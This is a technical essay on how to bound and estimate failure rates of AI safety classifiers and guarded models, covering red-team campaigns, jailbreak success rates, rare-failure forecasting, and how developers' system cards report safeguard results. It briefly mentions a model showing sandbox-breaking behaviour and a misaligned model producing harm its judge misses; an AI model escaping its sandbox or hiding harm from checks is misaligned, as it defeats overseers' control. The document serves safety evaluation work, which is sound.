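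A clean result can be more or less convincing, depending on what else might explain it. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is $p$ or that it is half of $p$. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

For 520 tests and a $p$ of 0.1%, $\Lambda$ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the tests should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. The table gives the number of clean tests needed for each strength of claim, with the accepted risk of false certification in the top row.

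| Claim | $p$ = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. If deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur calculates that the odds have to fall a hundredfold. The number of tests also depends on the alternative hypothesis. Against a classifier that never fails, a tenfold shift in the odds at a $p$ of 1% would take 230 tests instead of 458.

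A single failure can count in a classifier's favour. If the higher failure rate is 1%, 520 tests would produce about five failures, so seeing only one multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by nearly seven. If the higher rate is 0.1%, seeing one failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 1.5. These odds concern only how often the classifier fails on random inputs. A failure that an attacker can reproduce at will is a serious weakness, however rare it was in the test.

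### Comparing two classifiers

Showing that one classifier fails less often than another takes many more tests than bounding one classifier's failure rate. An evaluator who runs 299 tests and sees no failures can put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires 3,679 tests of each classifier. With 520 tests of each, the chance is only about 23%.

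Those numbers assume that the two classifiers are tested on different items. Testing both on the same items usually reduces the number needed, because only the items on which they disagree help show which is better. In the best case, where the better classifier catches everything the other one does, about 1,340 shared items would be enough. In practice, each will catch some items that the other misses, so more items will be needed.

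### A separate bound for each length band

If a classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 unsafe items, its overall upper bound is 0.30%. Suppose only 20 of the items were long:

| Words | Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Bound if all three must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 900 | 0.33% | 0.45% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 80 | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 or more | 20 | 13.9% | 18.5% |

The evaluator can't rule out that the classifier misses one long input in seven. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same 13.9% limit for an automated evaluator that made no false detections on 20 components, and notes that the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for kinds of component outside the test. Drug-safety specialists already do such calculations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends applying the rule of three to age and gender groups as well as to everyone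 in a trial.

The last column is higher because three bounds give three chances of error. To keep the overall risk $\alpha$ at 5%, the evaluator divides it among the $M$ bands, so the rule of three becomes roughly $\ln(M/\alpha)/n$. $M$ has to include every band tested. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that counting only the categories that had no failures makes the bound too low, because those categories were chosen after seeing the results.

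The number of tests needed per group increases less when groups are added than when the true failure rate is close to the claimed limit. In the example with a true rate of 5% and a claim that the rate is below 10%, Priye and colleagues find that each group needs 179 tests when there is one group, 287 when there are five and 450 when there are fifty. If the true rate in each of the fifty groups were 9%, each group would need 13,407 tests.

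An evaluator can combine the bands into a bound for deployment. Suppose 30% of the unsafe inputs in real use have 10,000 words or more, compared with 2% in the test. In the worst case consistent with zero failures in the test, all the failures in real use are in that band. The bound is then 30% of 13.9%, or 4.2%, which is 14 times the 0.30% the evaluator would have reported from the whole test set.

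### When test items resemble each other

All of these calculations assume independent tests, which variants of one request are not. The design effect measures how much information is lost:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of similar items in each group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one, and the 520 tests carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

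Measured correlations can be higher. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, used the same 350 prompts in many conditions and found a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt. Its 8,830 responses therefore provided about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and its published error margins should have been about 2.3 times as wide. Similar items don't necessarily bias the estimate itself. In *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, 10,709 prompts come from 1,452 underlying harms, but averaging within groups of related prompts changed the main result only from 0.82 to 0.80.

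Adding more variants of the same request soon stops helping. As *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows for human ratings, the effective sample size of a single group can never exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation within the group. At a correlation of 0.1, a million paraphrases of one request give no more information than ten independent requests. The uncertainty is also hard to estimate from few groups, so Anglin applies a further correction, which lowers the effective sample size by another quarter when there are only ten groups.

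Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent tests. A better method is the beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate. For 520 tests with no failures, in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, this model gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate, compared with 0.57% if the tests were independent and 1.9% using the effective sample size. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures is 77% under this model, compared with 59% for independent tests.

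A test with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for standard errors that takes groups into account, using how far each score lies from the average. When the classifier succeeds on every item, all these differences are zero, and so is the standard error. An evaluator can instead take the correlation from an earlier test in which the classifier did fail, or report the bound for several plausible values of the correlation.

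### What a failed red-team campaign proves

Red-teamers choose each prompt based on the results of earlier ones, so thousands of prompts that fail to get past a classifier don't count as thousands of tests. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires different people, or a different random seed for an automated attack, with nothing passed on from the first. By this reasoning, Anthropic's 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 red-team queries can't be entered into the Clopper–Pearson formula as 2 failures in 226,000 trials.

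One campaign can still be strong evidence. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the same procedure would break a weak classifier, and $q_0$ the probability that it would break a strong one. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, they multiply the odds that the classifier is weak by

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Using Kaur's illustrative values:

| Breaks a weak classifier | Breaks a strong classifier | Failed campaigns | Odds of weakness fall by a factor of |
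|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 3 | 729 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

A single failed campaign like the one in the top row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean tests on fixed prompts for distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If an attack breaks strong and weak classifiers equally often, as in the bottom row, its failure doesn't indicate which kind is being tested, even if the attack works 90% of the time.

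To estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$, evaluators have to run the procedure against one classifier known to be weak and one known to be strong. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) includes a control of this sort. Its automated attacks start from a different random seed each time, and the researchers also run them repeatedly against a model with no defences to see how consistently they succeed.

A handful of control runs isn't enough. Suppose a team breaks the weak classifier in all five campaigns against it and the strong one in none of five. At 95% confidence for each, the true success rate could be as low as 55% against the weak classifier ($q_1$) and as high as 45% against the strong one ($q_0$). In that worst case, a failed campaign against the new classifier lowers the odds that it is weak by a factor of only 1.2.

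Attackers can also keep trying. If the failure rate is 0.57%, the upper bound after 520 clean tests, someone with 100 independent attempts has a 44% chance of getting at least one through. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for AI agents attempting a dangerous task in several steps. In its example, the agent has failed all ten test attempts at each of four steps. These results support a claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task, but the number of attempts the claim covers depends on what the agent loses when it fails. The claim covers at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

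The calculation assumes that, whatever happened in earlier attempts, no attempt in deployment is more likely to succeed than the corresponding attempt in the test. Someone attacking a classifier learns from each refusal, so later attempts may well be more likely to succeed. Testing can't confirm the assumption unless the testers learn in the same way.

### Inputs the sample could not contain

Suppose a share $a$ of the unsafe inputs in deployment are longer than anything in the test set. If $f_{\text{in}}$ is the failure rate on inputs of the lengths tested and $f_{\text{out}}$ the rate on longer ones, the overall rate is

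$$f = (1-a)f_{\text{in}} + a f_{\text{out}}$$

Testing short inputs lowers the upper bound on $f_{\text{in}}$, but $f_{\text{out}}$ could still be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If $a$ is 5%, the upper bound on $f$ is 5.5% after 520 tests without a failure and 5.0% after 100,000. More tests on short inputs can't bring it below 5%.

Having too few test inputs of some kind is less of a problem than having none. If no kind of input is more than $c$ times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployed failure rate is at most $c$ times the rate on the test distribution. In the length-band example, long inputs made up 30% of unsafe inputs in deployment and 2% in the test, so $c$ is 15 and the bound is 4.5%, close to the 4.2% from the worst-case calculation. If the test set leaves out a kind of input, $c$ is infinite and there is no bound.

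Collecting a few long items is a safer way to fill the gap than assuming, for example, that the classifier fails no more often on long inputs than on short ones. In *LongGuard*, every guard tested failed more often on long inputs. Adding 29 long items to the 520 short ones would lower the bound from 5.5% to about 0.55%, provided the long items are representative and the classifier flags them all.

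## Estimating failure rates too low to count

A random test of $n$ items with no failures supports an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, so a million tests without a failure can't rule out a rate of one in a million. Even lower rates can matter. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

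Researchers have three ways to estimate such rates with far fewer tests. They can measure how close each test came to failure and extrapolate, sample from an altered system that fails more often and correct for the alteration, or break a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Most of this work concerns language models, whose answers vary at random. Most safety classifiers give the same verdict every time they get the same input, so an evaluator first has to define a classifier's failure rate.

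### Randomness in outputs and in inputs

A language model normally picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it picked tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Each request $x$ therefore has its own failure probability $p(x)$, which is often tiny but above zero.

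A probe or guard model that compares a score with a threshold gives the same verdict on the same input every time. For such a classifier $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and submitting one input a million times reveals no more than submitting it once. (A guard model that writes out randomly sampled reasoning before its verdict is an exception.) The randomness has to come from somewhere else. One choice is the inputs:

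$$\text{failure rate} = P_{x \sim D}\,[\text{classifier passes } x]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of unsafe inputs in deployment. This is the false negative rate, and it has no value until the evaluator specifies $D$.

The other choice is the whole guarded system. The model's answer $y$ is random even if the classifier isn't, so each request has a probability

$$p_{\text{sys}}(x) = P_{y}\,[\,y \text{ is harmful and the classifier passes it}\,]$$

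With a deterministic input classifier, the system's failure probability is zero for every request the classifier blocks and equals the model's own failure probability for every request it passes. A low system failure rate may therefore result from the model's refusals rather than the classifier.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A query with a failure probability of 1% will usually pass a single test, but it is much closer to failure than one with a probability of one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences to forecast the worst of many thousands of queries from a test of a few hundred:

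1. Draw test queries at random from the deployment distribution and measure $p$ for each.
2. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, to the ten highest scores. Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

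Converting $Q(n)$ back to a probability gives the forecast for the most dangerous of $n$ queries.

The straight line is an assumption. According to extreme value theory, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution. The upper tail of one of these, the Gumbel family, is straight on this scale. The team gives reasons to expect a Gumbel tail and then checks the forecasts against data.

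On the original scale, the line means that $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has a $p$ above $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has a $p$ above $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75. The forecast $p$ is then $10^{-4.5}$ for the worst of 10,000 queries and about $10^{-3.4}$, or 1 in 2,400, for the worst of 100,000.

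The same line gives the share of queries whose $p$ exceeds a chosen level, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of $n$ queries once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

That chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous.

For the main tests, a language model wrote queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 or more. It compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. To save computation, the team mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

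| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest $p$ in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen $p$ | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecast of the highest $p$ was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the remaining 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated the highest $p$ in 34% of cases, and the normal distribution did so in 72%.

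In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled at least 100 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key words. In some cases, a deployment set of up to 10,000 queries contained a query that succeeded more than half the time, although no test query had. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

To use the method on a deterministic classifier, an evaluator needs another measure of closeness to failure, such as the distance between the classifier's score and its threshold. Suppose a guard model flags all 1,000 unsafe test items, but 1 in 100 scores within 4 points of the threshold and 1 in 1,000 scores within 2.5 points. The distance shrinks by 1.5 points each time the items become ten times rarer. If that trend continues in a straight line, the distance reaches zero at about 1 in 46,000 items, which is the forecast false negative rate.

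Jones and colleagues didn't test whether classifier scores follow such a line, and they may not. The new attacks that got past the prompt-injection detectors in Biswas's tests didn't have scores close to the detection threshold, so a line through the scores of familiar attacks might not have predicted them. An evaluator with 10,000 labelled items can check the line by fitting it to 500 of them and comparing the forecast with the results on the rest.

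### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Measuring a $p$ of 1 in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to one query. Angell and colleagues reduce this with importance sampling, which uses the same kind of weights as an enriched sample of traffic. They alter the model so that it refuses less, sample $k$ answers from the altered model, and have a judge model decide whether each is harmful ($h=1$) or not ($h=0$). The estimate is

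$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{altered}}(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is a thousand times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who sampled 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

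The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could give, because the estimate leaves out any that the altered model can't produce. It also shouldn't differ too much from the original, or a few answers with very large weights will dominate the result. The team therefore blends the two models, or lets the altered model begin an answer and the original finish it. The team uses a tenth of the queries to search for the settings that should make the estimates vary least.

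The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The team compared them against 10,000 ordinary answers per query, which is too few to check the lowest rates. A query with one harmful answer in 10,000 could have a true probability between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800, and the team left out queries with no harmful answers. The estimates go as low as 5 in a trillion, and trusting them at that level depends on the mathematics and on the altered model being suitable.

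The team then studied how much the wording of a request affects $p$. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and estimated $p$ for all 7,725. Rewording often changed $p$ by several orders of magnitude. For example, Qwen2.5 7B had a 0.02% chance of giving a harmful answer to one request in its original wording and a 45% chance in another. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor measure of the request's overall risk.

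To test prediction, the researchers put a random 30% of the paraphrases in an evaluation set and the rest in a deployment set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with $p$ at or below $\tau$, the predicted chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

These predictions were close to what the team found in the deployment set, but the test was easier than predicting the risk from new requests. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request were in the deployment set was $0.7^{25}$, or about 1 in 7,500, so almost every request appeared in both sets. Keeping all paraphrases of a request in the same set would have made the test harder and more useful. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst evaluation query, because $F(\tau)$ is 1 above that point. Extrapolating further requires a fitted tail like the one Jones and colleagues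 use, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates in that method.

An evaluator can use importance sampling almost unchanged on a guarded system by counting an answer only if it is harmful and the classifier passes it. This requires access to the protected model's weights, which outside evaluators of closed systems don't have. To apply the method to a classifier alone, the evaluator samples inputs instead of answers, using a source that produces more of the inputs the classifier misses. The importance weights then depend on how probable each input is in real traffic, which nobody knows. A language model that simulates users would supply these probabilities, but the estimate would then apply to simulated users rather than real ones.

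### Splitting a rare failure into commoner steps

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. Let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_L$ be a series of events, each contained in the one before, with the actual failure last. Then

$$P(F_L) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_L \mid F_{L-1})$$

In this invented example, a classifier scores inputs from 0 to 1 and misses any unsafe input it scores below 0.50. The evaluator tests 1,000 unsafe inputs at each step and sets each of the first three limits so that the 100 lowest-scoring inputs fall below it.

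| Step | Inputs tested | New limit | Share below it | Share of all unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any unsafe input | 0.97 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Score below 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Score below 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Score below 0.75 | 0.50 (missed) | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |

After each of the first three steps, the evaluator makes 1,000 new inputs from the 100 lowest-scoring ones. A program changes them slightly at random, keeps or undoes each change so that the results still follow the original distribution, and rejects any change that takes the score back above the limit. The whole procedure takes 4,000 tests. A random sample of 4,000 unsafe inputs would have had a 67% chance of containing no misses.

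Small errors multiply across the steps. If the true share were 0.12 at every step instead of 0.1, the failure rate would be about 1 in 4,800, roughly twice the estimate. Each step's sample also has to represent all inputs below the limit, which is hard to guarantee when all the new inputs are derived from the same 100 old ones.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies the method to neural networks with randomly drawn inputs, so the outputs don't need to be random. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues do the same for language models. They make the models always pick the most likely token, so the prompt is the only source of randomness. A formula turns random numbers into strings of tokens that serve as prompts, and subset simulation estimates how often these prompts cause extremely long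 or repetitive answers. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internals.

This is the closest template for a deterministic classifier. However, the formula does not require the tokens to form sentences that people would write, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

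The method also needs a score that changes steadily as inputs approach failure. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn this score from labelled examples. In their language-model test, the score is the position of a response's activations along one direction inside Llama Guard 3. The study doesn't measure how often Llama Guard misses harm, because Llama Guard's own verdict determines which responses count as jailbreaks.

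The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28% either way, so the result shows agreement within that uncertainty, as the paper acknowledges. The test was also easier than searching for an unknown rare failure. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the overall rate was low only because the team multiplied the success rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000. The team also corrected the estimates using the learned score's precision and recall, measured on labelled data from the target distribution, and anyone with that much labelled data already knows a good deal about the failure rate.

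The choice of score mattered more than the number of samples. A distance measure that had done well on images of handwritten digits was off by 57% on the jailbreaks, and increasing the sample from 20,000 to 500,000 per step didn't remove its bias.

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that holds even if the evaluator stops at an intermediate step. If the estimate at each step is not too high on average, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

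$$\hat P \le \frac{P}{\delta}$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimate and $P$ the true probability. This limits overestimates only. At 95% confidence, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 implies a true rate of at least 1 in 200,000, but the true rate could be far above the estimate. A safety claim needs a limit in the other direction.

Evaluators can use the classifier's own score instead of learning one. They also need to generate realistic inputs that stay unsafe, which is harder. Random changes can make an unsafe text harmless, as can translation or encoding, so someone has to check the labels of the new inputs at every step.

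### Changed traffic

Each method estimates a failure rate for one distribution of inputs, and a small change in that distribution can greatly change the rate of rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. In one of their experiments, users tried to make a model reveal a password. The squared error of Jones and colleagues' forecasting method rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others.

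Jones and colleagues tested changes in the number of queries but not in the kind. They say developers can build test sets from past usage or a small trial release, but accept that this doesn't cover changes over time. They also suggest repeating the forecast as new queries arrive during deployment. Wang and colleagues tested their method on a new style of attack. The old correction gave an estimate that was 42% too low. Recalculating the correction reduced the error to 3%, but required labelled examples of the new attacks.

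### Attackers who choose their inputs

An attacker who carefully chooses 100 queries may cause more failures than a forecast for 90,000 random queries predicts, because the chosen queries don't come from the distribution the forecast describes. Angell and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B a set of 100 harmful requests up to 100 times each. The model gave a harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the most dangerous of the 25 paraphrases.

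Jones and colleagues simulated only attackers who don't adapt and left adaptive ones to later work. They also point out that a search for failures can find some that are too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking at the wrong kind of input. They recommend weighing the assumptions behind searching for failures against those behind estimating their rates.

Their forecasts can also help plan a red-team campaign. In 223 simulated choices between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks, choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

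### Errors in the judging model

When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber them, just as a labeller's can in a sample of traffic. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the judge would call the original model's answers harmful, rightly or wrongly. It can also make the error more variable. Ordinary refusals are rarer in the altered model's output than in the original's, so each carries a large weight, and wrongly calling one harmful can greatly change the estimate. Experts should therefore check the answers the judge called harmful, starting with those that have the largest weights.

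Judges can also miss harm. Angell and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge doesn't detect. They hope for better judges and argue that, because these will probably cost more to run, methods that need fewer answers will become more valuable. Jones and colleagues avoided a judge by measuring the probability of fixed sentences or key words, but the probability of a fixed sentence doesn't cover other ways of giving the same harmful information.

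### Kinds of failure absent from the sample

Extrapolation assumes that the worst inputs in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, the strongest attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contained none, the line through the test scores described only the weaker attacks, and the forecast was too low.

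The same happened with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability, over all deployment prompts, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues had found their own forecasts were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis can explain both results, since random variation among the top test scores tends to push the forecast up, while a kind of input missing from the test set pushes it down.

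They change the model instead of the forecast. Training it so that its highest risk scores follow the line cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. But the training data included the rare kinds of input, so the method doesn't help with kinds that nobody has thought of. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

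The other two methods can also miss whole kinds of failure. Importance sampling may not reveal a harm that the altered model almost never produces. Subset simulation moves towards failure from the lowest-scoring inputs it has found, so it can miss a separate group of failures that small changes to those inputs don't reach. If a classifier confidently passes harmful requests in very long documents, a chain that starts from short messages may never reach those documents.

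An evaluator can measure this weakness by removing a known kind of attack from the test set, estimating the failure rate without it, and comparing that estimate with the rate when the attack is present at a realistic frequency. Repeating this for several kinds of attack gives a rough idea of how much too low the estimate could be if another kind is missing.

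## Coverage in developers' reports and public scorecards

Readers of a published safety score usually can't add a long document to the test and run it again, so they have to work out from the developer's account which inputs the score covers, and often they can't. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from developers of leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests. No result came with a measure of how similar the test items were to each other.

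Even exact counts can be hard to interpret. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. A user gets one response at a time, so the share of harmful responses matters more, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't include enough information to calculate it. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%.

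### A short reporting template

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each type of harm. It is meant for tests of language models that found no failures. A classifier makes two kinds of error, and both can change with input length, so this shorter version leaves out some of Kaur's statistical fields and adds recall and false positives by length band:

| Field | What the evaluator reports |
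|---|---|
| Object | Classifier alone, model alone or whole system, with versions and test dates |
| Policy and threshold | The rules that define "unsafe", the score that triggers a flag, and the data used to choose it |
| Types of harm | Number of unsafe items of each type, and who labelled them |
| Safe inputs | Number of ordinary inputs and of hard negatives, with their sources |
| Turns, languages, formats | Number of items of each kind |
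| Attacks | Families used, families kept out of training, fixed or adaptive, effort budget |
| Unit of counting | Prompt, response, conversation or red-team campaign, and the number of variants per request |
| Results by length band | Unsafe items tested and missed, safe items tested and flagged, with a 95% interval for each rate |
| Exclusions and errors | Items removed, inputs cut short, unreadable verdicts, timeouts |
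| Claim | The inputs and failure rates that the results support, and the pass mark set in advance |

The length bands should extend to the longest input the service accepts. If the evaluator tested nothing in a band, the band should still appear, with a zero.

Reports and scorecards should have a field for exclusions because evaluators sometimes remove the items that matter most. One version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, has 2,100 questions. According to Kaur, this version omits questions with highly sensitive keywords, partly because the filters on commercial services would have interfered with the test. That makes sense for testing what a model knows, but someone evaluating the filters would want to include those questions.

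A pass mark is useful only if the developer sets it before seeing the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next risk threshold for biology, but he asks what higher number would have reached it. For harms too rare to measure with any practical test, Kaur wants the developer to state that a clean result can't establish safety and to name the other evidence it relies on.

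### Whether the score includes the safeguards

Many scores in system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) measure the model alone, while others measure it together with its classifiers. The two can differ greatly: in one cybersecurity test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the score fell from 78.8% to 1.0% when the safeguards were switched on. The lower score measures resistance to attack only if the testers were trying to get past the safeguards.

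Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from performing some biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. Readers need to know which configuration produced each number, since a misuse result for Mythos is weak evidence of what users can get from Fable.

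Tests of dangerous capabilities usually leave the safeguards off on purpose. Google left them off for outside benchmarks of how well Gemini 4 Carbon finds, exploits and fixes software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Such scores indicate how much the safeguards have to prevent, but not how well they work.

OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra fill in several reporting fields for the model. The OpenAI system card has separate sections for jailbreak tests with fixed prompts and in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that its challenging requests came from production traffic and human red-teaming. It also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, which rules out the possibility that the model got safer just by refusing more. However, these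 results measure the model's answers, not a classifier's performance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates capabilities from safeguards. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Scores from before and after that change are for different systems, which is why the template includes versions and dates.

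Developers also revise cards after publication. OpenAI expanded the limitations in the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card six days after releasing the card, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Developers sometimes support a claim about a new model with results from an older one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. That comparison may be reasonable for capabilities, but an activation probe reads one model's activations, so an evaluator has to test it again on each new model.

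Google published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has sections on safeguards that operate while the model is running, monitoring after launch and independent external testing. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model card summarises the red-team results as having "satisfied required launch thresholds". A reader can't tell from that how hard the testers tried or how often they succeeded.

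Even in the longer report, Mowshowitz often found scores he could not interpret. He also complains that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. If a developer publishes counts for every model on every test, readers can choose their own comparison.

### Percentages without counts

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on three of its products. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, because it could come from fewer false alarms or from more missed harm.

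A classifier might flag 1,090 of a million inputs, including 90 of the 100 unsafe ones. Removing 55% of its flags would leave about 490. If all the removed flags were false alarms, the classifier would still catch 90 unsafe inputs. If correct flags and false alarms were removed in equal proportion, it would catch about 40. Only a test on known unsafe inputs can distinguish the two cases.

The 55% figure also combines two types of harm. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, so if there were no other blocks, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. Biologists would have noticed a smaller improvement than the overall figure. Fable's classifiers also block most biology research tasks by design. Blocking a researcher's harmless project is a false alarm if the policy covers only harmful requests, but it is correct under Anthropic's broader policy.

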